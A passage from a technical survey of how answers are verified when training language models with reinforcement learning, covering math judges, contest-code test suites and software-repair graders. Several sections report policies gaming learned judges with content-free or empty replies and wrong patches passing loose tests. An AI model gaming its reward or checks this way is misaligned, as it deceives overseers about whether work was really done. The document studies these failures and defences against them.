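Huang and colleagues built a similar cascade from Math-Verify and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained as a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR problems and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. The cascade raised the average from 55.0% to 57.3%. It lengthened training by 25.7%, far more than TinyV's 6%, probably because this judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

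They also tried two specially trained judges: general-verifier, a publicly available model of the same size, and their own fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model. For each cascade, the table shows its accuracy on a fixed set of responses to DeepScaleR problems and the best score the policy reached when trained on its verdicts.

| Model added to Math-Verify | Precision | Recall | Score after training |
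|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3% |
| general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6% |

For every 1,000 correct responses, Math-Verify alone accepts 935, along with about 5 wrong ones. With the untrained DeepSeek model, the cascade accepts 968 correct responses and about 14 wrong ones. Replacing the DeepSeek model with general-verifier improves both figures, to 987 correct and about 6 wrong, but the trained policy scores no higher. The fine-tuned model has better recall than the untrained one, but the policy trained with it scores lower because it learned to game the verifier.

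xVerify, a family of models trained to decide whether an answer matches a reference, had similar results. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, Huang and colleagues measured an average precision of 90% and recall of 78% for a 3-billion-parameter version, compared with 68% and 49% for the untrained DeepSeek model. But Gupta and Joshi reported that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

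One reason is that the rules make few mistakes for a learned model to correct. On DeepScaleR, even a perfect judge could change the verdict on only 65 of every 1,000 correct responses. The policy can also learn to avoid some false negatives. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add the box that Math-Verify looks for, which leaves fewer errors for a more flexible judge to fix. The usual benchmarks also have short, easily checked answers, so they barely measure skill on problems whose answers are hard to check.

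If this explanation is right, a learned judge should help more where the rules miss more correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify recognises only 47% of correct responses, adding general-verifier raised the trained policy's score on graduate-level science questions from 41.4% to 45.0%. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR and on their own collection of problems whose answers are equations, sets and other mathematical objects. They compared Math-Verify, general-verifier and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as verifiers, and found that a strong model verifier mattered most on their own collection, which was harder to check.

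Offline accuracy is also measured on a fixed set of responses, whereas a policy's responses change during training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, found that judges are highly sensitive to the structure of their input and transfer poorly between subjects. Specialised judges were the most accurate but missed some correct answers, while general models accepted more correct answers but were less consistently accurate. Low accuracy can still harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% improved it.

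### Ranking responses within a verdict

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes HERO, short for Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization, which keeps the rule's verdict as the main part of the reward. HERO adds a small amount that depends on the score from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics.

They keep the rules because the reward model accepts too many wrong responses when used alone. On 750 responses to HardVerify-Math problems, the better of two Math-Verify set-ups accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. With a score of 1 or more counted as acceptance, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 91.7% of the correct responses and 46.4% of the wrong ones. Raising the cut-off to 7 reduced these figures to 62.4% and 18.1%, both worse than the rules achieved. Gupta and Joshi cite another test in which the same reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong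 responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot.

The scores are more useful for ranking. In groups sampled from one training step, a response the rules accepted scored higher than one they rejected 79% of the time on average, and 92% of the time in the median group.

HERO first splits a group of rollouts by the rule's verdict. Within each class, it rescales the reward model's scores, written *s*, to a narrow range:

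*rejected: reward = −α + 2α × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest + ε)*

*accepted: reward = (1 − β) + 2β × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest + ε)*

"Lowest" and "highest" are the extreme scores within the class, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The team sets α and β to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and to 0.1 for the rest. With 0.1, rejected responses get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1. A rejected response therefore always gets a lower reward than an accepted one, however highly the reward model scores it.

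The table shows an invented group of four responses, with α and β set to 0.1. The last two columns show the results of applying GRPO's formula, first to HERO's rewards and then to the rule's verdicts alone.

| Response | Rule verdict | Score | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO | Advantage, rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | 4 | 0.90 | +1.70 | +1.73 |
| B | Rejected | 6 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
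| C | Rejected | 3 | −0.02 | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| D | Rejected | 1 | −0.10 | −0.80 | −0.58 |

Response A is the only one in its class, so its score is both the lowest and the highest there, and the formula puts its reward at the bottom of the accepted range. B has the highest score of all the responses, but its reward is still far below A's. If B is a correct answer that the rules missed, HERO roughly halves its penalty. TinyV would give B the full reward if it classified it as correct.

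HERO has a larger effect when the rules reject the whole group. If they had rejected A too, the four rewards would be 0.02, 0.10, −0.02 and −0.10. The advantages would then be +0.28, +1.39, −0.28 and −1.39, whereas rules alone would make them all zero. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, setting α to 0.05 would give the same advantages. The narrow range therefore limits the reward model's influence only in groups with both verdicts. In unanimous groups, the reward model alone determines which responses training favours, so HERO gets a training signal where the rules provide none, but it relies on the less reliable verifier to do so.

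The second part of HERO gives each problem a weight. The weight depends on σ, the standard deviation of the reward model's scores in the group, and on σ̄, the running average of σ over earlier groups:

*weight = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−5(σ − σ̄)))*

The weight ranges from 0.5 for a group with nearly equal scores to 2 for a group with widely spread ones. In the example, σ is 1.80, so the weight is 1.73 if σ̄ is 1.5. The paper's appendix gives different constants, with a range from 0.4 to 3 and a steepness of 6 instead of 5.

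In the paper's formula, HERO multiplies every reward in the group by this weight, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then cancel it. The weight has an effect only if HERO applies it after that division or skips the division. The paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that HERO applies the weight after the division. In the paper's experiments, the weighting raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on tests with easily checked answers and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math.

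### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained it on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, 2,000 with hard-to-check answers, or 1,000 of each. The easy tests are four standard benchmarks. The hard tests are HardVerify-Math and about 750 textbook questions. On these, GPT-4o compares each response with the reference answer.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Rules alone | HERO |
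|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO has the highest average in every row. It also led in all six comparisons that used OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, beating the better alternative by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Adding the reward model's score to the rule's verdict worked much less well, reaching at most 61.4% on HardVerify-Math across three weightings, against 73.2% for HERO. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference.

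Surprisingly, the policies trained on hard-to-check problems did worse on the hard tests than those trained on easy-to-check ones. How the team selected the problems may explain this. They ran a model on 40,000 problems, then drew the easy-to-check set from those where the rules accepted the model's answer and the hard-to-check set from those where the rules rejected it. The rules can reject an answer because they misread it or because it is wrong, so the hard-to-check set probably includes many problems that are hard to solve. The low scores of the policies trained on it are therefore weak evidence about the effect of answer format alone.

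Using a model judge gives part of the same gain. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared each response with the reference and supplied the reward, the policies trained on the three kinds of data scored 62.5%, 54.5% and 63.3% on the hard tests. HERO scored 3.8, 2.0 and 0.8 points higher. In the first and third cases, this lead is much smaller than HERO's lead over rules alone.

### When the policy games the learned model

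A more accurate verifier can make a worse reward, as Huang and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a judge on about 20,000 examples of judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Training with this judge seemed normal for about 450 steps. Then the reward jumped, while GPT-4o judged the same policy's responses less favourably. The policy had learned to produce replies with no mathematical content that the fine-tuned judge accepted as correct, and its benchmark scores eventually collapsed.

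The score of 55.6% for this run comes from its best checkpoint, so it doesn't show the collapse. The same judge hurt training more on other data. On Skywork-OR1, the best score was 55.5%, against 58.7% with rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, the policy reached 35.9% on the science questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

To measure how common this weakness is, Huang and colleagues gave a range of judges 13 kinds of replies that contained no valid answer, across 471 problems. One small mathematics model approved one kind 77.9% of the time. Fine-tuning made their own judge more vulnerable, raising its approval of one kind from 21.7% to 35.0%. The untrained DeepSeek model also approved many of these replies, although no policy had gamed it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, the same judge could fail with a stronger policy.

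Larger judges were usually safer, but specialising in mathematics seemed to make them less safe. Qwen2.5-72B approved 1.2% of the replies on average, while the mathematics version of the same size approved 12.0%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with much higher approval rates for content-free replies, averaging 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. The difference between the two Qwen2.5-72B figures may be partly due to the instructions, because Huang and colleagues explicitly told their untrained judges to reject nonsensical answers. A low approval rate in one test therefore does not show that a judge is safe with other prompts or replies.

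Policies do find these weaknesses in training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same content-free reply. In another, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses.

### Classifiers and hardened judges

Judges that give a verdict without written reasoning did much better in Huang and colleagues' tests. The two xVerify models approved at most 1.1% of any kind of reply with rates reported in the paper's main comparison. The team then trained a policy using Math-Verify followed by the larger xVerify model. The average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the final policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 20.4% for the best of the earlier cascades. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading reply can steer a judge's written reasoning, which a classifier doesn't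 produce. They also suggest that training a model to choose only between correct and incorrect teaches it to ignore superficial features. The cause is uncertain because the policy result comes from a single training run and xVerify differs from the other judges in its training data as well as its output.

AceMath-7B-RM also outputs only a score, but policies still gamed it. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems using only its scores, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH problems fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. On easily checked problems, accuracy stayed near 80%. Unlike xVerify, the reward model had no reference answer and no rule-based checker in front of it. These differences may matter more than the form of its output. HERO adds back the rule-based checker, but still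 depends on the reward model's scores when the checker gives every answer in a group the same verdict.

Developers can also harden a judge by training it to reject replies it wrongly approved. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. A fresh search still found replies that the hardened judges approved 8.75% to 31% of the time. Another method, training the judge on truncated responses labelled as incorrect, reduced approval of known content-free replies to 0.1%, but only in offline tests.

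Hardening leaves gaps, so a developer needs a way to notice gaming during training. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. This check covered only a small fraction of the responses, since a single training step produced 8,192 rollouts, but it showed that the judge's rewards had stopped tracking correct answers.

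## Running contest programs on hidden tests

Unlike a rule-based mathematics checker, a contest judge must run an unfamiliar program, often dozens of times. Its verdict depends on the test inputs, the expected outputs, how it compares outputs and the machine that runs the program. Codeforces and LeetCode keep their hidden tests private, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriContest*, so developers who grade or train models on these problems build their own judges and often write their own tests.

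### One submission in the judge

In Codeforces problem 25B, a program must split a phone number of 2 to 100 digits into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. Suppose a model writes a C++ program that splits the number into pairs if its length is even. If the length is odd, the program prints the first three digits and a hyphen, then the rest in pairs. It correctly prints "123-45-67" for 1234567, but for 123 it prints "123-", which is wrong because no group follows the hyphen.

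The judge first extracts the program from the response. It can reject a correct response if it extracts an abandoned draft instead of the final version. It can also fail a correct program by running it the wrong way. Some judges pass input to a complete program and read what it prints, while others call a named function. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, found that models trained to write fast code tended to leave out the wrappers that function-calling judges need, so they graded these models on printed output.

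The judge then compiles the program, whose behavior can depend on the settings used. Codeforces compiles on Windows and reserves 256 megabytes for the stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. A correct program with very deep recursion can finish there but crash on a machine with a smaller stack. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) copied the site's compilers and settings in *CodeHacker* to avoid such differences.

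Next, the judge runs the program in a sandbox on a test input and monitors its time and memory, which a problem might limit to two seconds and 256 megabytes. The program fails if it crashes, exceeds a limit or prints a wrong answer on even one test. The sandbox that He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* stops a program only when it uses more than 50 gigabytes. That cap protects the training machine from runaway programs, but it is about 200 times higher than a 256-megabyte limit and so cannot enforce one.

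Time limits favour fast programming languages. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on 232 problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and China's national olympiad. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 33.3% of them on a single attempt in Python and 46.1% in C++. The team attributes such differences to the speed of C++. Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses did much better in Python, which the team attributes to their training data. Rejecting a Python program that uses a good algorithm but runs out of time is a mistake only if the time limit is not part of the task.

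Finally, the judge compares the printed output with the expected one. Suppose a problem asks for a string of digits to be split into groups of two or three, and the stored output for 123456 is "123-456". A program that prints "12-34-56" is also correct, but a judge that only compares text rejects it. This problem needs a special checker, a program that tests whether an output has the required properties. Here it must confirm that each group has an allowed length and that the digits match the input. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) lists other cases, such as problems that accept any valid path through a graph or a decimal within a permitted error. Interactive problems need an interactor, which responds to the program's queries as it runs, for example by returning "higher" or "lower" after each guess at a secret number.

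Special checkers can have bugs. In CodeContests+, a public collection of contest problems with generated tests, the checker for the phone problem ignored a hyphen at the end of a line, so it would accept "123-", the one kind of wrong output this program produces. After Shi and colleagues repaired the checkers for 1,000 problems, the share of correct programs accepted rose from 95.5% to 96.6%, and the share of wrong programs rejected rose from 82.1% to 84.0%.

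Writing a special checker can be as hard as solving another contest problem, for instance when the checker must decide whether two graphs have the same structure. Some developers avoid writing them. Wang and colleagues left problems that need special checkers out of OJBench. The sandbox used by He and colleagues cannot handle problems with several valid outputs, as they acknowledge, so it can reject correct programs.

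### Why wrong programs pass

Suppose a developer draws test inputs at random from a pool, and a bug shows up on a fraction *p* of that pool. One test misses the bug with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table gives this probability for three bugs and the number of tests needed for a 99% chance of exposing each one.

| Share of inputs that expose the bug | 8 tests miss it | 80 tests miss it | Tests for a 99% chance |
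|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 1.7% | 90 |
| 1% | 92% | 45% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% | 4,603 |

The phone program fails only on three-digit numbers. If a generator picks each length from 2 to 100 equally often, 80 random tests miss the bug 44% of the time. A person who thinks to try the shortest odd length needs one test. If a problem allows lists of up to 100,000 entries and a bug appears only on lists of length 1, 80 random tests would miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

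Random tests are also bad at exposing slow algorithms. A sorting program that always splits the list around its first element needs about two million comparisons for 100,000 numbers in random order. If the numbers are already sorted, it needs about five billion, but a random generator will practically never produce a sorted list of that length. Small tests miss slow algorithms too. The program in the first section that counts the letters in every stretch of a word passes every test on short words.

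The formula treats *p* as a single number, but wrong programs differ greatly in how easily they fail. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, collected 100,000 wrong programs that people had submitted to 500 Codeforces problems. They had models write tests from the problem statements alone. One test by Qwen3-32B exposed 50.8% of the wrong programs, five exposed 82.3% and twenty exposed 95.7%. If every wrong program had a 50.8% chance of failing each test, five tests would have exposed 97% and twenty practically all. The first few tests catch the programs that fail on many inputs, leaving programs that are much harder to expose.

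Early code benchmarks had few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which gave the 164 short Python exercises in the HumanEval benchmark 80 times as many tests. Models' scores fell, and the largest drop was 19.3% to 28.9% of the previous score, depending on how many attempts per problem were allowed.

Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on OJBench, whose problems are much harder. They used the contest organisers' tests, an average of 17 per olympiad problem and 64 per ICPC problem, and found that every model's score fell as they applied more of them. When a program must pass every test, adding tests can never raise a score. A lower score shows that the added tests rejected some programs, but those programs may be correct if the tests are invalid. Invalid tests are unlikely to explain the fall here, because the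 team had first removed problems whose tests rejected contestants' correct programs.

### Inputs aimed at particular programs

Two systems from February 2026 look for inputs that expose wrong programs instead of relying on chance. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose among 64 programs for the same problem without knowing the correct outputs. They ran all the programs on the same inputs. For each input, each program in the largest group with matching outputs got a vote, and the program with the most votes was chosen. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), voting on 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests selected correct programs more often than voting on 64 random inputs.

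The team then trained a model to find better inputs. It receives a problem and two programs, experiments with them in a sandbox and writes a generator that produces one input. The reward is 1 if the input is valid and the programs' outputs differ, 0 if the outputs match and −1 if the input is invalid. The table shows how often the selected program was correct when 512 inputs were used per problem. The two policies are Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

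| Policy and benchmark | Random choice of program | Vote on random inputs | Vote on trained model's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion, USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| 30 billion, OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| 235 billion, USACO | 75.4% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| 235 billion, OJBench | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.6% |

The advantage over random inputs ranges from 0.8 to 4.4 points. Voting can also fail no matter how good the inputs are, because the largest group of programs may share a mistake.

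The search also found programs that a benchmark had wrongly marked as correct. In one problem, a program must find the largest total it can get by repeatedly removing two neighbouring numbers from a list and adding their difference to the total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had passed every benchmark test printed 159 and 167. The correct answer is 159, reached by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79, which are neighbours by then. The program that printed 167 had ignored part of the rule about neighbours. When a problem has only one valid output, such a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, but someone still has to work out which.

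Shi and colleagues had models try to break one program at a time, as contestants do on Codeforces when they "hack" a rival's submission. Their system, CodeHacker, reads the program, runs it on small inputs and calculates how many steps it would need in the worst case. It then writes an input meant to make the program fail. The expected output comes from a reference solution already known to be correct, so the model cannot introduce an error into it.

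CodeHacker can also far outdo random tests by deliberately searching for strings that a program will confuse. Some programs save time by converting each string to a number, called a hash, and treating two strings as equal if their hashes match. With about four billion possible hashes, two random strings almost never have the same one. But among 75,000 random strings, which form nearly three billion pairs, there is roughly an even chance that some pair does. CodeHacker finds such a pair and puts both strings in one test. This method broke every submission that used hashes of this kind, about 0.4% of the total.

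Finding an input that breaks a given program is hard for models. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 tests, the best model, Qwen3-32B, found one for 43.8% of programs. Two human experts averaged 93.3%, but on only 20 problems. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that printed wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow and 22.3% of those that used too much memory. In Shi and colleagues' later experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests but failed the official ones, and 23.8% with its reasoning mode switched off.

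Adding CodeHacker's inputs to CodeContests+ raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 85.7% to 96.3% on ordinary problems, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on problems with special checkers. CodeHacker made these inputs to break programs from the same collection, so the improved tests may miss more of the bugs in new programs. Scores for programs written by models fell only slightly when they were regraded on the new tests. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning went from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 2% of DeepSeek's previously passing programs and 7% of Qwen's failed the new tests.

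### Making a new set of tests

A new test set needs a validator, generators, a reference solution and sometimes a special checker. DeepSeek's method, described earlier, relied on existing correct and incorrect submissions to sort good tests from bad ones. Zhou and colleagues' AutoCode automates more of the work by having a language model write each component.

The validator is a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the problem statement. AutoCode's model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that each break a rule slightly, then three candidate validators. The system keeps the candidate that classifies the most inputs correctly. It chooses a special checker in a similar way, using 40 outputs with known verdicts. For an interactive problem, the model writes versions of the reference solution with small bugs, such as < replaced with ≤. The system prefers an interactor that accepts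 the original and rejects as many of the buggy versions as possible.

Shi and colleagues found validators in CodeContests+ that were too strict or too loose. One problem allowed memory blocks of size 1, but its validator rejected them, so no test could expose a program that handled them badly. Another problem limited a social network to 100,000 friendships, but its validator allowed almost two million, so a correct program designed for the stated limit could run out of time. The team used models to repair validators and checkers but needed human experts for up to 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems.

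Generators are programs that produce inputs, so a model can write one to create a list of 100,000 numbers instead of printing each number itself. AutoCode uses one group of generators to cover small inputs exhaustively, another for random and extreme values, and a third for inputs designed to slow down inefficient algorithms. The validator discards any inputs that break the rules. When Zhou and colleagues removed the third group, the share of wrong programs accepted rose only from 1.3% to 1.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Large inputs from the other generators may already have caught most slow programs.

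The reference solution supplies the expected outputs. For an existing problem, this can be a program accepted by the official judge. A new problem has no such program, so AutoCode's model writes both an efficient solution and a brute-force one, which tries every possibility and is less likely to contain a mistake. The system keeps the problem only if the two programs' outputs are consistent. This check raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. The brute-force program often cannot finish on large inputs, so mistakes that appear only on those inputs can go undetected.

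Xie and colleagues ruled out invalid inputs by requiring a machine-checked proof that each generator follows a formal version of the problem's rules. Their generators produced an average of 246 tests per problem, and these tests ran 99.6% of the lines in the reference programs. That figure covers only correct programs, so the tests may still miss a wrong program's bug if it occurs in a case that the reference handles without special code.

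Their benchmark also measures whether models can replace testing with proof. A model writes a formal specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof covers every permitted input, including those no test would include. The strongest of the ten models tested, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 97.5% of problems when it had to write only the program and on 6.8% when it had to write all three. A proof helps only if the specification is right. The team found 60 specifications that were too loose, including one that accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list.

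### Error rates in both directions

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoCode with four older test sets on 7,538 problems. For each problem, they took 13 correct and 13 incorrect human-written programs and checked how often each test set's verdicts matched the official ones.

| Test set | Agreement | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
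| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 250 are correct. At these rates, HardTests would accept 186 correct programs and 91 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted programs would be wrong. AutoCode would accept 215 correct programs and 28 wrong ones, so about one in nine would be wrong. Training a policy with either set of tests would reward some wrong programs and leave many correct ones unrewarded.

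AutoCode did much better on 720 recent Codeforces problems, accepting 1.3% of wrong programs and rejecting 1.2% of correct ones. This second comparison used programs written by models instead of people, and a newer model, GPT-5, wrote the tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better tests. The team could not run the older methods on these problems.

Shi and colleagues measured very different error rates for some of the same test sets. On ordinary problems, they found that CodeContests rejected 1.0% of correct programs and accepted 23.7% of wrong ones, compared with 46.3% and 7.7% in the table. They had first removed invalid tests, which made up 28.6% of the collection. An invalid input can make any program fail, so a test set that includes such inputs rejects many correct programs and makes the valid tests look stronger than they are.

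In the table, CodeContests+ rejects 31.6% of correct programs. Shi and colleagues measured 4.7% with its original tests and checkers on problems that need special checkers. Invalid tests cannot explain this gap, because they made up only 0.3% of the collection's tests. The two teams used different problems and submissions, and Shi and colleagues ran only C++ programs under Codeforces' own compiler settings. Neither paper establishes which difference matters, but an error rate depends on the whole judge and the programs it graded, so it may not carry over when another developer reuses the tests.

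### The same program on another machine

Chambon and colleagues trained models to write faster programs by rewarding speed as well as correctness. They compared local execution, in which test programs competed with the training system for processors, with a separate cluster that isolated each run. When they reran unchanged code locally on the same tests, the share of human solutions it beat on speed shifted by 41.2 percentage points on average. A program faster than 70% of human solutions could therefore appear faster than only 29%. The team also tried to convert local times into cluster times using 36,660 pairs of measurements, but the conversions were less accurate than guessing the average every time.

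Timing errors matter more when tests are short. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average. Even on the isolated cluster, the team had to correct for a fixed shift of 0.053 seconds between older and newer measurements, or 60% of that average. They added tests with larger inputs, which made real differences in speed easier to tell from noise. The slowest 5% of the new tests took at least 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for the originals.

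Variation in running time affects a pass-or-fail verdict less than a speed ranking, because a shift of 0.053 seconds rarely matters under a two-second limit. It does matter for programs that run close to the limit, and each extra test is another chance for a busy machine to slow them past it. Suppose ten large tests each have an independent 2% chance of pushing a correct program over its limit. The program then fails at least one of them 18% of the time, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ is 0.18. Developers can raise the limit to avoid this, but some slow algorithms will then pass.

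Sandbox software can also cause wrong verdicts. He et al. found that their first method of running tests in parallel could crash the sandbox and produce incorrect results, so they replaced it. They also compared their sandbox with PRIME's, which is also used in training, and found that PRIME's occasionally marked correct programs as wrong. They give no error rate and were evaluating their own sandbox, so this is weak evidence about which is better.

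Running known correct programs through the judge is a simple way to find such faults. He et al. kept a coding problem only if its supplied solution passed every test, and had 13,700 problems left after removing duplicates. However, a check run on an idle machine will miss timeouts that appear only when the machine is busy with training.

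## Grading repairs to real software with hidden tests

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually grade and train agents on changes that programmers have already made to public projects, because those changes often come with tests, which saves writing new ones. However, the programmers wrote those tests for their own fix, so the tests may give the wrong result for a different fix.

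### From a merged change to a task

Each task starts from a merged pull request, which is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers have accepted. Many pull requests respond to an issue, a public bug report or feature request. A program splits the change into the fix, which becomes the reference patch, and the tests that came with it. It then restores the repository (the project's files) to its state before the fix and packs it into a container with the software it needs. The agent receives the issue text and the old repository, and submits its own patch.

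The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, check the repair. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass with or without the reference patch, check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. This grading requires a project that still runs, whereas a reward model such as SWE-RM scores a repair without running the code.

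The benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, made this format standard. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to *UTBoost* (2025). Developers now produce thousands of training tasks in the same way. Before admitting a task, they normally check that its tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. That check covers only two versions of the code, so it doesn't show whether the tests give the right result for any other patch.

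### Two wrong verdicts from one test

Suppose a bill-sharing library has a function that divides an amount in pence among several people. A user files an issue reporting that splitting 1,000 pence three ways gives 333, 333 and 333, which loses a penny. The user wants shares that add up to the full amount and differ by at most a penny. The maintainer's reference patch distributes the leftover pence one at a time, starting with the first person. The fail-to-pass test splits 1,000 three ways and requires exactly 334, 333 and 333. A pass-to-pass test splits 900 three ways and requires 300 each.

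One agent's patch adds one penny to the first share whenever the division leaves a remainder, and both tests pass. But 1,100 pence split three ways leaves a remainder of two, so the patch returns 367, 366 and 366, which is still a penny short. The verdict is a false positive, and a test with 1,100 pence would have prevented it.

Another agent hands out the leftover pence starting with the last person. Its shares for 1,000 pence are 333, 333 and 334, which meet the user's request, but the patch fails because the test requires the larger share to come first. A developer could prevent this false negative by rewriting the test to check only the total and how much the shares differ or, if the order matters to users, by adding the required order to the issue.

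### An audit of 21,099 training tasks

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of error in three public collections of training tasks: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. They filtered the tasks in two stages, which they call pipelines.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 21,099 |
| No container or no reliable measurement | −893 |
| Failed the standard check | −2,345 |
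| **Left after the first pipeline** | **17,861** |
| Tests too loose | −5,351 |
| Tests too restrictive | −3,143 |
| Tests aimed at something other than the issue | −885 |
| Reference patch does not fully fix the issue | −926 |
| Judge failed or produced an unusable rewrite | −56 |
| **Left after the second pipeline** | **7,500** |

The first pipeline runs each task's tests on the old code and on the code with the reference patch, and records which checks change from failing to passing. It uses no language model. In 1,652 of the tasks that failed, the reference patch did not pass the tests that came with it.

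In the second pipeline, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B acts as a judge. It can read the issue, the tests and the reference patch, and run commands in the task's container. It decides whether the reference patch fixes the issue, then whether the tests check what the issue describes, and finally whether the issue mentions everything the tests require.

To assess the tests, the judge writes patches and scores them with the program that computes the reward in training. Some patches are plausible but wrong, such as a partial fix that someone might write from the issue alone. If one of these gets full reward, the tests are too loose. Other patches fix the issue differently from the reference patch. If one of these gets no reward, the tests are too restrictive.

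This way, the team found 5,351 tasks, 30% of those that ran properly, in which a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward. In a task from the image library Pillow, a user reports that inverting a black-and-white image causes an error. The only test that decides the reward calls the invert function and discards the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes. Another task is to rename a class. A patch that kept the old name and added the new one as an alias passed all 20 tests.

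One of the restrictive tests is for a program whose help text omits an option. The judge added the option to the printed text, as the user wanted, but got zero reward because the test required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

The judge may rewrite an issue but may not change the tests. In one task, a user of a project generator reports that existing files disappear if a script fails during generation. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests cover a different failure, so an agent that fixed only the reported problem would get no reward. The judge extended the issue to cover any failure after generation starts. It made such additions to 1,233 of the 7,500 tasks it kept. It considers rewriting an issue only after approving the tests, because otherwise it could compensate for an overly restrictive test by adding the reference patch's internal details to the issue.

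Generating an issue from the tests ensures that the issue mentions whatever they check, but it doesn't make the tests check enough. Scale-SWE generates its issues this way to make them agree with the tests, and its accepted tasks were the least likely of the three collections to need a rewrite. But 35.5% of its tasks had loose tests, the highest share of the three.

The audit's rewards come from running the patches, but a model classified the patches as right or wrong, and nobody independently re-ran the examples. If the patches it classified as wrong really are wrong, 30% is a minimum, because it may have missed shortcuts that a better model would find.

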